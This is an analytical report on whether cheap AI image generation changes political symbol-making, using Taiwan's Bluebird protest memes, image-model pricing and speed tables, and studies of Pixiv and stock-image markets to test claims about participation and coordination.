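# Cheap AI image generation and political symbols: cost, participation, iteration and coordination

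## The argument and its background

A generative image model is an AI system that makes or edits a picture from a written instruction. These systems reached the general public in 2022, and people now make more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's models alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). Parties, protest movements and their opponents use these tools for jobs that posters and newspaper cartoons have long done, such as mocking a rival, advertising a march or giving supporters a common emblem. Scholars of political communication disagree about whether cheap pictures change how people act together in politics or only add to the number of pictures.

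In *The First Mass Protest on Threads*, Weener and Chang (2026), two researchers at Dartmouth College, give a compact version of the case for change. They studied Taiwan's Bluebird Movement, a youth-led protest that began in May 2024 against a plan to widen the legislature's powers of investigation. They found AI-generated animals circulating on Threads, Meta's microblogging platform, both as emblems of the movement and as partisan insults. In their review of earlier research, they call generative AI a "phase change in symbolic production costs". These costs are the money, time and skill needed to make a picture that stands for a group, cause or idea. They write that anyone with a smartphone can now produce a high-quality image in seconds at a marginal cost (the cost of one more image once the model has been trained) close to zero. They infer that more people will take part in making images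 and that symbols that help people coordinate will proliferate.

The preprint, which Chang and Weener (2026) posted under the same title with their names in the other order, also included "rapid iteration" between those two consequences. The published version omits it without comment. Iteration still belongs in the argument, because new image-makers who each stop at a first attempt would produce more pictures but not necessarily better ones.

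### The links of the argument

The argument is that cheap images lead more people to make them, more makers lead to faster revision, faster revision leads to more symbols, and more symbols make coordination easier. Any of these steps could fail even if the others held.

The premise about cost concerns pictures of things that do not exist, such as the bird-deer hybrid and the whale wrapped around Taiwan that appear among the Bluebird images. Such pictures had stayed expensive even though phone cameras had made an extra photograph almost free and copying an existing picture cost nothing. The premise holds only if someone who cannot draw can get a usable picture of this kind quickly, on a device they already own, for little or no money. Speed has improved since the protests. In March 2025 OpenAI warned users that a detailed picture could take up to a minute, and in September 2026 it announced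 a model with up to 50% less delay than the previous one.

Whether image generators increase participation depends on what was keeping people out. They greatly help someone who has a good joke about a legislator but can't draw, but not someone who has no joke or doesn't want to post about politics under their own name. To measure participation, researchers have to count people rather than images, since a tenfold rise in images could come from the same accounts each posting ten times as much.

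Iteration requires makers to use the time they save for revising and to have some way of telling which versions are better. The word also covers two different activities. One person may keep revising a single picture, as in the examples accompanying OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), where a user gives a photographed cat a detective's hat and a monocle, then moves it into a video game, then asks for a wider view. Or a crowd may keep altering one another's pictures, which requires people to see them and care enough to respond with their own. A better editing tool directly helps a person revising alone, but its effect on a crowd is much less certain.

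More images yield more symbols only if some of the extra images come to mean the same thing to many people, and most never do. Getting people to coordinate around a symbol is harder still. A coordinating symbol is an image or sign by which people recognise allies and expect the same action from them, so its value to each user depends on how many others have adopted it. Ten competing emblems could therefore serve a movement worse than one. Having more candidates helps if people settle on a few of them, or if different symbols suit different groups and occasions without conflicting. Weener and Chang's short passage assumes that one of these conditions holds, which is probably the weakest point in the argument as they state it.

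The argument applies to hostile symbols as well as friendly ones. In Dartmouth's *How AI-Generated Cartoons Reshaped Taiwan's 2024 Protests* (2026), Chang says AI tools have made it "incredibly easy" to produce cute pictures that demean a group's political opponents, and he expects more of them.

### How a model turns text into a picture

A text encoder converts the written instruction into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that partly capture its meaning. A second network then builds a picture to fit those numbers, usually in a compressed form that a decoder expands into pixels. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad, 2026) describes three methods of building the picture. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture remains. An autoregressive model predicts the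 picture piece by piece, much as a language model predicts the next word. A flow-matching model follows a straighter route from noise to picture and so may need fewer steps. Companies have moved between these methods. OpenAI (2025), for example, describes its older DALL·E as a diffusion model and the generator it built into ChatGPT in March 2025 as autoregressive. The model learns how images relate to language and to each other by training on huge numbers of online images and texts. The developer pays for that training once, and each further picture needs only another run of the finished model, which is why the marginal cost can be so low.

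These designs have no place to store an exact requirement such as "four objects" or "the sign reads OPEN". Abdoli and colleagues say this is why counting and lettering remain harder than mood or colour. They tested four commercial systems on 48 difficult prompts, with one AI model writing the marking criteria and another applying them. Gemini 3 Pro Image scored 84.8 out of 100 and FLUX.2 scored 82.3, compared with 65.7 for Ideogram 3.0 and 63.3 for Hunyuan 3.0. Gemini and FLUX.2 lost marks mainly for wrong counts and malformed shapes, while Ideogram and Hunyuan more often garbled text. The prompts described photographs, so the scores are only loosely relevant to political art. A cartoon toad has few details that a model can get wrong, and a placard with a slogan and a date has more, though all four systems correctly spelled a street address on a mailbox in one worked example.

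### Symbols, memes and two kinds of cost

A symbol depends on a shared understanding among the people who use it. The Mandarin word for blue bird, *qīngniǎo*, resembles the name of Qingdao East Road, where the first Bluebird demonstration took place. Only readers who know the pun will see a picture of a blue bird as a reference to the protest. In its 2025 launch post, OpenAI similarly attributed the precise meaning of logos and diagrams to "symbols that refer to shared language and experience". An image model can draw the bird in any style, but it can't supply the shared experience.

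The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in 1976 for a unit of culture that spreads by copying. Weener and Chang use it in nearly that sense, for cultural information that spreads through imitation and variation. In everyday speech, it means a picture, phrase or clip that people copy, alter and pass on. A meme is therefore a format, and generative AI is one way to produce things in that format. People can make memes without AI, for example by captioning a photograph, and an AI picture is a meme only if people copy or alter it.

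Production cost covers everything up to the finished image. Distribution cost covers getting that image in front of people, such as printing and postage for a leaflet, fees for an advertisement, or months of work building an online following. Either cost can fall without the other falling.

### Three waves of visual politics

*The Meme Is the Message* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which first circulated as *Generative Memesis* (2024), studies the 2024 US presidential election. It divides the history of visual politics into three waves, based on the difference between these costs.

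Printed posters and cartoons were the first wave. Printing cut the cost of each copy because one drawing could be reproduced thousands of times, but someone still had to make the drawing, run the press and distribute the copies. Organisations with money and staff did most of this work. Internet memes, the second wave, cut the cost of distribution. A person could show strangers a picture without paying a printer or persuading an editor, and Weener and Chang likewise credit Twitter and Facebook with lowering the cost of broadcasting. Generative AI, the third wave, cuts the cost of production by automating the drawing, but it does not directly help the image reach an audience.

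The scheme simplifies the history a little. Long before image generators, websites let anyone type a caption over a stock picture, so the meme era had already made one kind of image easy to produce. The third wave adds original pictures made to order.

Cheap image generation also separates producing content from curating it (choosing, captioning and posting images), two jobs that used to be more closely linked. Chang and colleagues describe this split, and use the term "generative memesis" for communication in which people no longer pass the same meme from one to another, because AI produces a customised visual for each occasion. For example, a feature that OpenAI released in September 2026 lets ChatGPT users attach the prompt to an image they share, and the recipient can run that prompt with their own photographs and details. People then copy the prompt, and the resulting pictures may differ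 a good deal from one another. That hardly matters for a joke, but it could be a drawback for an emblem that strangers must recognise at a glance.

### From posting to sharing

Weener and Chang divide the path from a finished image to any political effect into supply, exposure and engagement. Supply is what people post. Exposure is what a platform's ranking system places on users' screens, and researchers usually measure it in views. Engagement is how viewers respond, by liking, replying to or reposting a post. A reply can signal anger as easily as agreement, so reposts are the better sign that a viewer wants others to see the image.

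The three stages can give different results for the same material, so which posts appear more successful can depend on the stage a researcher measures. On Threads, posts attacking the Taiwanese president's party drew 28% more views than posts attacking the main opposition party, but the posts attacking the opposition drew 45% more reposts.

Simple arithmetic shows where cheap production enters:

total reposts = number of posts × average views per post × reposts per view

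An image generator raises the number of posts. If users spend the same amount of time on their feeds, the extra posts mostly divide a fixed number of views, and each post gets fewer on average. Total reposts of political images may therefore not change. They rise only if viewers repost a larger share of what they see, which could happen if makers use fast revision to produce more appealing images. Even if the total stays the same, one side may gain at another's expense by taking a larger share of the views.

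The measures also miss the least-viewed posts, because Meta's research library reports no view count for a post with fewer than 100 views. If cheap tools mainly produce images that almost nobody sees, any analysis based on views will miss much of their output.

### An assertion in a literature review

Weener and Chang do not test the link between cost and any of its supposed consequences. The passage on costs takes up three sentences of their literature review. Their research questions are about how exposure and engagement diverge between the parties, which kinds of text and image predict engagement, and how protesters and their opponents use generative AI. The published version cites the election study by Chang and colleagues to support the passage, but that study examines how users engaged with different types of Instagram image, which comes much later in the causal chain than the cost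 of making one.

The Bluebird data could not easily settle the matter either. The posts run from May 2024 to June 2025, when image generators were already in common use, so they include no period of expensive images for comparison. The paper contrasts Bluebird with Taiwan's Sunflower Movement, the student-led protest of 2014, which came before such tools existed, but it has no matching set of Sunflower images. Even with one, a simple before-and-after comparison could not separate the effect of cheap images from the effect of Threads, which launched in July 2023. Chang told Dartmouth that users of Taiwan's earlier platforms had mostly seen posts from people they knew, whereas Threads relies largely on algorithms to choose what appears. Taiwanese protesters thus gained a new way to reach strangers at about the same time as they gained cheap images.

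The authors acknowledge that an observational study of one movement on one platform cannot establish causes. They also note that they measured the circulation of posts, not whether anyone protested or voted in the recall elections that followed.

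## What it costs to make an image

Someone who wants a cartoon toad in a politician's suit can usually get one without paying. OpenAI made the image model it released in September 2026 available to all ChatGPT users. Google made its Nano Banana 2 model free in the Gemini app, according to AI Central's *The Visual Cost Collapse*, a newsletter article on the launches of February 2026. The user still needs to put effort into describing the picture and take time to wait for it and check whether it came out right.

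A company that offers free images still pays for the chips and electricity used to make each one, and it has already paid to train the model. It covers these costs with money from subscribers, business customers or investors, and it could start charging free users. The best public clue to the cost of one more image is the price companies charge software developers for each request they send through an API, an interface that lets other programs use the model. That price may be above or below the computing cost, so it is only a rough guide.

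### The price of one picture

OpenAI bills developers by the token, a small unit of a model's output. It lists a price of $30 per million image output tokens for both versions of its current model, GPT-Image-2.6. Flare is built for speed, and Sunburst for detail and precise editing. A picture at one of the model's settings uses 823 tokens and costs about 2.5 cents, according to the calculator in OpenAI's developer guide.

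GPT-Image-2.5, the September model, has the same price per token. Segmind, a company that resells access to image models, calculated from its bills for 14 test requests that a 1,024 × 1,024 pixel image used 200 tokens at low quality, 443 at medium and 1,760 at high (*GPT Image 2.5 API*, 2026). At OpenAI's rate, these cost 0.6, 1.3 and 5.3 cents. The written prompt added about 0.05 cents.

OpenAI first sold this kind of image generation to developers in April 2025, at roughly 2, 7 and 19 cents an image (*Introducing our latest image generation model in the API*, 2025). OpenAI's product page for the same model, *GPT Image 1*, lists slightly lower output prices. The table below compares output prices for a square picture, in US cents. The figures for later models come from OpenAI's *GPT Image 1 mini* and *GPT Image 1.5*, *GPT Image 2 low vs medium vs high* by Joe of SimpleMetrics (2026), and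 Segmind's token counts.

| Model | Released | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1 | April 2025 | 1.1 | 4.2 | 16.7 |
| GPT Image 1 mini | October 2025 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | December 2025 | 0.9 | 3.4 | 13.3 |
| GPT-Image-2 | April 2026 | 0.6 | 5.3 | 21.1 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | September 2026 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 5.3 |

Between April 2025 and September 2026, the price of generating an image fell by about 45% at low quality and 68% at medium and high quality, although GPT-Image-2 cost more than its predecessor at medium and high. The price at the cheapest setting has barely changed since October 2025, when a picture already cost half a cent, so by then money was no longer a serious obstacle for someone making a few dozen pictures.

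The quality labels also changed meaning along the way. A developer on OpenAI's forum worked out how GPT-Image-2 counts tokens and published the formula in *Gpt-image-2 output pricing calculator*:

tokens = q × s × (2,000,000 + width × height) ÷ 4,000,000

Here q is 16 for low quality, 48 for medium and 96 for high, and s is q times the picture's short side divided by its long side, rounded. A medium square picture comes to 1,756 tokens, almost exactly what Segmind measured for a *high* quality square picture from GPT-Image-2.5. The old medium formula also predicts token use at the new high setting to within four tokens for the two other sizes Segmind tried. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.5 Flare* warns developers that the GPT-Image-2 calculator does not estimate the newer model's token use, and a shift in the quality labels would explain why.

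Segmind describes the change as a fourfold price cut. That is accurate only if the new model's high-quality images look at least as good as the old model's, and Segmind did not compare them. Part of the apparent saving may come from using less computing for images labelled "high quality".

Oddly, the formula also means that a landscape picture can cost less than a square one with fewer pixels. At high quality, GPT-Image-2.5 charges 4.1 cents for 1,536 by 1,024 pixels, against 5.3 cents for the smaller square. A picture of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, large enough for many printed posters, costs about 10 cents. Google's prices are similar. AI Central lists a Nano Banana 2 picture at 6.7 cents for the smallest of three sizes, 10.1 cents for the next and 15 cents for the largest.

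### How long it takes

The newest models can return a picture in seconds. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) says that the company's November model works 50% faster than before and that Flare can finish in as little as six seconds at low quality. Business Today's *Google launches Nano Banana 2 Lite with 4 second AI image generation* (2026) reports that Google advertises about four seconds for a smaller model.

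These times are for fast settings or small models. A complex instruction can still take up to two minutes, according to OpenAI's developer guide. In Segmind's tests, GPT-Image-2.5 took between 14 and 41 seconds per picture. Sunburst was slower than Flare at every setting, with no clear difference in quality when drawing from scratch. A high-quality square picture took 153 seconds with GPT-Image-2, the spring model, and 22 seconds with GPT-Image-2.5 Flare, although Segmind ran those tests on different days with different instructions.

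Developers also want faster generation because it lets each chip serve more users. Microsoft AI says in *Pushing the quality-cost frontier with MAI Image 2.6* that its Flash model is 2.8 times faster than GPT-Image-2 at medium quality, with "72% greater efficiency". Such gains reduce the provider's costs, but users pay less only if the provider passes on the savings.

### Running a model at home

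The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained network for others to download. Users pay no fee per image, but they need suitable hardware. In February 2026, the Chinese company Alibaba announced Qwen-Image-2.0, which has 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The newsletter AI Central reports that it could run on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Alibaba had released the previous version for free use about a month after announcing it, and AI Central expected the same for Qwen-Image-2.0.

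AI Central describes each picture made at home as costing nothing, but that leaves out electricity. Suppose the graphics card draws 350 watts, takes 30 seconds per picture, and runs on electricity priced at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Each picture then uses about 2.9 watt-hours and costs about 0.06 cents. A slower card or a larger picture could raise the cost several times over, but it would still be small.

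A data centre could use more or less energy than the home estimate, since its models may be larger and its chips more efficient. The price of a picture gives only a loose upper limit on energy use. OpenAI charges 1.3 cents for a medium-quality picture, which would buy about 66 watt-hours of electricity at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than 20 times the home estimate.

The price of the card matters far more than the price of electricity. If the card cost $1,500, the owner would have to make about 118,000 pictures before it saved money over GPT-Image-2.5 at medium quality, which would take 41 days of continuous running at 30 seconds per picture. Few political volunteers would buy a card for this purpose. The most likely users of a home model are people who already own the hardware, perhaps for games, and people who want pictures that a commercial service would refuse to make.

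### The fixed cost of training

A developer pays to train a model only once, so the training cost per image depends heavily on how many images people make with it. OpenAI replaced GPT-Image-2.5 with GPT-Image-2.6 after eight weeks, at a time when people were making about 4 billion images a week with its tools. That rate gives about 32 billion images in eight weeks, so a training bill of $100 million, an illustrative figure, would add about 0.3 cents to each. A developer with the same bill and a hundredth of the users would need to recover about 30 cents per image.

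Images can be nearly free to make even though leading models remain expensive to build. A protest movement can easily use image generators, but it depends on a company or on someone else's published model for them.

### The skill that remains

Image generators remove the need to draw, but users still have to know what they want and describe it, much as they would when briefing an illustrator. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* advises users to name the subject, composition, style and intended use, to put any required wording in quotation marks, and to list everything that must stay the same during an edit. It also tells them to change one thing at a time and inspect the result.

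Many people will never write such a brief, and companies have been adding features that don't require one. The September release of ChatGPT's image tools let users sketch a rough layout, start from a flyer template, or place a comment on the part of the picture they want to change. These features help people who can point to a problem but can't describe it. Someone making a simple joke needs even less help, because almost any picture of a toad in a suit will do.

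### Lettering, precise edits and recurring characters

Keeping the cost near zero is hardest when the user needs something exact. Lettering was image models' best-known weakness for years. Fortune's *OpenAI releases new image model* (2025) credits Google's Nano Banana Pro, released in November 2025, with handling text cleanly. Segmind later tested GPT-Image-2.5 with a bottle label carrying four pieces of text, including a tiny list of ingredients. Flare and Sunburst both spelled everything correctly, even at low quality for less than a cent. Segmind sells access to the models and used only one English prompt, so the test doesn't establish how often a crowded placard or a slogan in Chinese would fail. OpenAI still lists precise text placement as a limitation and suggests spelling out unusual names letter by letter. For a short slogan, though, the remaining work is mostly a few seconds of proofreading.

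Precise editing is harder. Segmind asked both versions of GPT-Image-2.5 to change two lines on the bottle label and leave everything else alone. Both versions wrote the new words correctly, but Flare visibly altered 31% of the pixels outside the target area and Sunburst altered 19%. Both also changed a yellow fruit on the label to orange to match the new flavour. Segmind then gave Sunburst a mask, a file marking the only area it was allowed to change, but the unwanted changes were just as large.

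OpenAI advertises more precise editing in GPT-Image-2.6, but in its guide it tells users who need part of a picture to stay identical to paste the edited portion back into the original. That takes photo-editing software and the kind of skill that image generators were supposed to make unnecessary. An edit like Segmind's costs only about 6 cents at OpenAI's rates. The main burden is rechecking the whole picture, which matters more for a photograph of a candidate, whose face might change slightly, than for a cartoon.

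A recurring character may not look the same in every image. GPT-Image-2.5 doesn't let users set a seed, a number that would reproduce an earlier result, so the same instruction gives a different picture each time. OpenAI acknowledges that its models may occasionally fail to keep a character or brand element consistent. AI Central reports that Nano Banana 2 can keep up to five characters consistent within one piece of work. A user can also supply an earlier picture as a reference for about a cent more. A movement that needs only a fixed emblem can generate it once and copy the file. GPT-Image-2.6 can produce a logo as an SVG, a format that stays sharp at any size because it stores shapes rather than pixels.

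### A thousand campaign images

Suppose a campaign wants 1,000 different square pictures, and a staff member earning $30 an hour spends one minute checking each. Checking takes almost 17 hours and costs $500, however the campaign obtains the pictures. The generator fees below use OpenAI's rate and Segmind's token counts. The $10 stock licence and the illustrator's two hours per picture at $30 an hour are assumptions, and actual rates vary widely.

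| Method | Obtaining the pictures | Checking them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator, medium quality | $13 | $500 | $513 |
| Generator, high quality | $53 | $500 | $553 |
| Stock licences at $10 each | $10,000 | $500 | $10,500 |
| Illustrator at $60 each | $60,000 | $500 | $60,500 |

Even if a stock licence cost only $1, the campaign would pay $1,000 for 1,000 pictures that it could generate for $13. Stock libraries are also unlikely to have a bird-deer hybrid or this week's joke about a legislator. Generation fees are so small that labour makes up at least 90% of the total cost. If the campaign rejected half its generated pictures and had to make 2,000, the medium-quality fee would rise by only $13, while checking would cost another $500. OpenAI's guide therefore advises developers to track the "cost per accepted image" rather than the price of each attempt.

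The example overstates the saving, because few campaigns would have commissioned 1,000 drawings. They would have paid for one good drawing and reproduced it. For a single emblem, the generator saves at most $60 at these rates, which hardly matters to a movement with thousands of supporters. The saving becomes large when a campaign wants many different pictures, such as one for each town, news story or group of voters. It also matters to an individual who would never have spent $60 on a joke. Cheap generation is therefore better evidence for more makers and more variety than for the claim that movements previously lacked emblems.

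### Costs that have not fallen

Printing 10,000 leaflets costs the same whether a person or a model drew the picture. If a group spends $1,000 advertising a $60 drawing, switching to a generator cuts its total bill by less than 6%. Groups with large followings or advertising budgets keep their advantage, which may grow once everyone can afford the artwork.

Viewers' time is also limited, however cheap the pictures are to make. If 10,000 people look at each of the campaign's 1,000 pictures for two seconds, they spend more than 5,500 hours in total, over 300 times what the staff member spent checking.

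Someone still has to decide what a picture should convey and check that it does. A model can draw a convincing chart from false numbers, and OpenAI advises users to check every figure on a generated slide, including any percentage the model added. Checking can also require local knowledge. A volunteer who didn't know the pun behind Taiwan's blue bird could approve a well-drawn picture of the wrong bird.

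Mistakes can also damage a group's reputation for honesty, and more pictures mean more chances to make them. If one picture in 200 contains a false detail that the checker misses, a set of 1,000 will contain about five such pictures. The risk is greatest with realistic scenes. OpenAI's guide includes an example prompt for a photorealistic crowd in Bethel, New York, on 16 August 1969, during the Woodstock festival. A movement could make an equally realistic picture of a crowd at its own rally for a few cents, but if reporters found that the crowd had never existed, they might also doubt the movement's genuine photographs.

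## Who makes images once they are cheap

Cheap generation can raise the number of images in two ways. People who made none before may start, or people who already made some may make more. Only the first is the "broader participation" that Chang and Weener expect. The two effects multiply:

images = makers × average images per maker

To tell the two effects apart, a researcher needs records that follow the same accounts from before an image generator became available until well afterwards. The records should show when each account first posted, how much it posted each month and which of its images were made with AI. The researcher also needs a comparison group, because a growing site attracts new image makers even without a generator. Even then, counting accounts is an imperfect way to count people, because one person may run several accounts and a newcomer to one site may have posted drawings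 on another for years.

The Bluebird data include the username behind each Threads post, so a researcher with access could count the accounts that posted AI-generated animals. Some of those accounts will have copied the picture from someone else, so the count would not measure how many people made images.

The balance between the two effects may also differ by political side. Freelon, Marwick and Kreiss (2020), whom Chang and Weener cite, found that right-leaning activists favoured high-volume, coordinated posting and left-leaning activists favoured spontaneous individual expression. If that carries over to image generators, they might mainly raise output per maker on the right and the number of makers on the left.

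### What the company totals show

In the first week after OpenAI added its new image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025, 130 million people used it to make more than 700 million images, an average of about 5.4 each, according to the news article *New Image Generator for OpenAI API*. This is good evidence that people who don't normally make pictures will try it when it's free. By comparison, Pixiv, the largest site for art in the style of Japanese comics and animation, had just over 100 million registered users after 17 years, and many of them presumably only look at the art.

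The first week was also a time of enormous publicity, and the count doesn't show how many people came back. By November 2026, people were making 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, but that total doesn't show how much of the growth came from more people and how much from more images per person. It could mean about 740 million people making the first week's average of 5.4 images each, or the original 130 million making about 31 each.

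An average also doesn't show how concentrated image-making was. The average could be 5.4 if every user in the first week had made five or six images. It would also be 5.4 if 117 million users had made one image each and the other 13 million had made 45 each, in which case a tenth of the users would have made more than 80% of the images.

The newer totals also include images that other companies' software requests through OpenAI's API, which makes it harder to estimate how many people are making images. The API's first customers for image generation included the design companies Adobe and Canva, the marketing company HubSpot and the web-hosting company GoDaddy. Someone designing a flyer in Canva is a maker in the ordinary sense, but a program that illustrates a shop's whole catalogue overnight may produce pictures that nobody looks at individually. The totals count both in the same way, so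 a campaign that ordered 1,000 pictures through the API would add 1,000 images to the total, though perhaps only one person was involved.

Counts of app users, by contrast, overstate how many people make images. Fortune reports that Google's Gemini had 450 million monthly users in July 2025 and 650 million in October, after the popular Nano Banana image model came out in August. Some of the new users probably came to make images, but the total also includes people who use Gemini only for other tasks, such as writing emails.

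None of these totals breaks images down by the maker's age, country, income or skill, or separates protest placards from birthday cards. They also mix pictures that people post publicly with pictures they never share. Public collections are a poor substitute. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) drew on 40 million images from CivitAI, a website where users of open-weight models share their work. OpenAI's tools now produce that many in under two hours. The study ran age-estimating software on about 40,000 of the CivitAI images and found that the women in them looked 24 on average and the men 31, with a strong emphasis on sexualised young women. These images reflect the taste of one community, so it would be a mistake to infer from them whether people use image generators for politics.

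### Newcomers on Pixiv

The best records of individual makers come from Pixiv. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) collected every post on the site from April 2020 to June 2023 for *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* They studied what happened after 3 October 2022, when the subscription writing service NovelAI launched an image generator that was unusually good at anime. Pixiv requires users to label AI images and uses its own software to detect unlabelled ones.

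In November 2022, about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv were already AI-generated. Illustrators who joined after the launch posted almost 90% of the AI-generated content. Only about 0.5% of the site's established illustrators switched to posting mainly AI images. More of them probably used AI, since the label for AI images would miss an artist who generated a rough sketch and then drew over it.

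AI brought in new image makers, but they were unusual. The table shows Kim and colleagues' figures for illustrators up to March 2023.

| Illustrators | Number | Average posts per month |
|---|---|---|
| Joined before the launch | 674,668 | 1.56 |
| Joined afterwards, posting mainly AI images | 23,145 | 15.31 |
| Joined afterwards, posting mainly other work | 109,495 | 3.09 |

Multiplying each group's average by the months its members were active gives about 690,000 posts from the AI newcomers and 558,000 from the other newcomers. AI users were about 17% of new illustrators but posted 55% of the new illustrators' work. Had they posted only as often as the other newcomers, they would have added about 139,000 posts. Roughly four-fifths of their output therefore came from their higher posting rate, and one-fifth from their joining at all. Most of the extra pictures came from new people who were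 each very productive, a case left out of the simple contrast between new makers and busier old ones.

Output was uneven even within this group. Members posted an average of about 15 pictures a month, with a standard deviation (a measure of how far individuals differ from the average) of about 30. Since nobody can post fewer than zero pictures, a spread that wide means some members posted far more than the average.

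Some of the newcomers might have joined anyway and drawn by hand. An earlier study of the same site, *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (2024), found that the total number of new creators grew after AI images arrived, while the number of new creators of human-made work fell by 4.3%. A drop of that size in Kim and colleagues' figures would be about 5,000 people, or a fifth of the AI newcomers. The two studies cover different samples, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that most of the AI newcomers would not have joined otherwise. Nobody knows how many were experienced artists using a second account, which they might do because many of the site's members dislike AI art.

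The 2024 study found 50% more new artworks but no corresponding increase in views or comments. If total views had stayed level, average views per new artwork would have fallen by a third. AI images still drew attention. Kim and colleagues found that recent AI illustrations by established Pixiv users averaged 63 bookmarks a month, compared with 75 for their other recent illustrations. Those users already had followers, so a newcomer could expect fewer bookmarks.

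Pixiv is a site for enthusiasts, and the data end when image generators were still new, just before the site restricted mass uploads in May 2023. People making one joke about a legislator probably behave differently from people who join an art site to post 15 pictures a month. Still, a large number of images doesn't necessarily mean that many people are making them. On Pixiv, a group equal to about 3% of the site's illustrators accounted for most of a change that reached more than a fifth of new illustrations.

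### Sellers of stock images

The market for stock images, the ready-made pictures that businesses and publishers license, allows a similar calculation for people who hope to earn money. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studied one of the largest stock-image platforms. In December 2022 the platform announced that artists could sell AI images if they labelled them, and the policy took effect six months later. The platform excluded AI images from one category, pictures that feature real brands or are meant for news.

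This gave the researchers a comparison group. They collected almost 3.3 million images under 1,841 search keywords, of which 395 were brands such as Starbucks. They measured how much the ordinary keywords changed after the new policy and subtracted the change in the brand keywords over the same months. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced the whole platform equally, such as a general rise in demand.

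In *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, presented at Northwestern University, Goldberg (2026) gives revised estimates that the policy increased image production by 136% and the number of active artists by 47%. These figures imply that each active artist produced about 61% more on average (2.36 ÷ 1.47). In proportional terms, slightly under half of the growth came from more artists and the rest from higher output per artist.

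That split is uncertain. In the 2025 version, images increased by 119% and artists by 88%, which implies that images per artist rose only 16% and that most of the growth came from new participants. That version also counted artists separately under each keyword, so a seller who used AI to expand from "tennis ball" to 20 other subjects would count as 20 new artists. The number of actual people may therefore have risen less than either estimate suggests.

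The study is stronger evidence that cost had been holding back some kinds of picture. Production rose by about 160% under keywords that had few images beforehand and by about 85% under those that had many. Total sales rose by 82% in the revised estimates, so buyers wanted at least some of the new images. Political images could follow the same pattern, with the largest gains for local causes and obscure jokes. The platform's data can't confirm this, because the category that included news pictures was closed to AI images.

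Goldberg and Lam found no clear change in how concentrated sales were across all sellers. They used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of sellers' percentage market shares, so a market with one seller scores 10,000. Among sellers who didn't use AI, the index rose by about 540 points from an average of 1,400, which is like going from seven equal-sized sellers to five. Sales in the growing part of the market were spread fairly widely among new AI sellers, while the older part shrank to fewer people.

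### Artists who leave, post less or earn less

The same policy reduced the number of active artists who didn't use AI by 29%, their output by 15% and their sales by 28%, according to Goldberg. The platform charges the same price for every image and pays artists a fixed share, so their income fell with their sales. Sales per remaining artist hardly changed, but the artists who stayed probably did worse than that average suggests. Goldberg infers from measures of image quality that weaker artists left, and their departure alone would have raised the average.

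Some artists left before they faced any competition. According to the 2025 version of the study, production dropped by about 11% in the six months between the policy's announcement and its start. The artists who left may have expected to lose money or objected to the decision.

Kim and colleagues compared established illustrators on Pixiv with comic artists, whose work was harder to automate because a character has to look the same from panel to panel. Only 4% of new comics were AI-generated. In a sample not filtered by popularity, illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to those of comic artists. The drop was 14.3% for illustrators who linked to sites where they earned money and 9.4% for the rest. It was also larger for those who drew characters that AI users had uploaded many images of, which suggests that competition for viewers was a cause. The illustrators most exposed to this competition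 responded by drawing characters from more franchises. Image models have since become better at keeping a character consistent, so comic artists may no longer be protected.

Other studies suggest that artists also react to how a platform treats them. On 11 November 2022, DeviantArt, a general art site, introduced its own image generator and began allowing members' work into AI training data by default. Lin's *Hiding From Generative AI* found that digital artists who didn't use AI then published 21% fewer works, compared with artists who make physical crafts. DeviantArt made both changes at once, so the drop could reflect lost viewers or a decision to keep new work out of the training data. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* studied two Chinese sites and found that creators became less active on Lofter after it launched an image generator and more active on Graffiti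 Kingdom after it banned AI art. A fall in uploads on one site is therefore weak evidence that artists have stopped making art.

Such departures are easy to miss in a site's total uploads. *At the edge of a generative cultural precipice* (2024) tracked uploads to three art sites up to October 2023 and found cases where the total rose while uploads from people who had joined before 2022 fell. AI may not be the reason. Any fixed group of members shrinks as people lose interest, so studies with a comparison group deserve more weight.

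In *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, Zhou and Lee (2024) found that artists who adopted image generators became more productive, although their work became less novel on average. This is the clearest case of existing makers producing more. On Pixiv, so few established members switched to AI that the effect was barely detectable.

Most evidence on freelance earnings comes from surveys of artists. In a survey by the Freelance League of Japan, about 12% of manga artists, illustrators and other creative workers said generative AI had reduced their income over the past year, including 2.7% who had lost more than half, according to The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI*. Those affected said clients wanted lower fees and shorter deadlines, often while requiring them to use AI. In a Nikkei survey of about 300 visual creators in spring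 2026, 22% reported such a loss, mainly because companies placed fewer orders, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact*.

The surveys covered different groups, so the difference between their results doesn't establish that losses doubled. Artists also can't always know why a client stopped hiring them, and those who had already left the profession may not have answered. Still, in both surveys a sizeable minority of respondents reported losses, though most did not.

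### The dispute over democratisation

Chang and Weener call the fall in costs a "democratization". The word can mean that many more people can make pictures, or that they have more power over which pictures the public sees and over the tools themselves. Much of the argument is between people who use the word in different senses.

Supporters of AI image generation have a good case that it widens access. *Is AI Art Another Industrial Revolution in the Making?* (2023) gives the example of small-business owners, who can now illustrate a website or an advertisement at almost no cost. A tenants' group or a student protester can do much the same. Ervik (2023), in *The Work of Art in the Age of Multiverse Meme Generativity*, goes further, seeing a chance to free visual culture from corporate property rights. Companies own popular characters, but people think and joke with them all the time, and image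 generators let anyone put them in new situations.

Critics reply that making an image doesn't mean anyone will see it. Ervik accepts this point, writing that on social networks "an unseen post might as well not exist". The Bluebird Movement had many free pictures, but its supporters still raised $2.6 million to display an advertisement in Times Square. Leading political accounts, which already have an audience, also use memes heavily.

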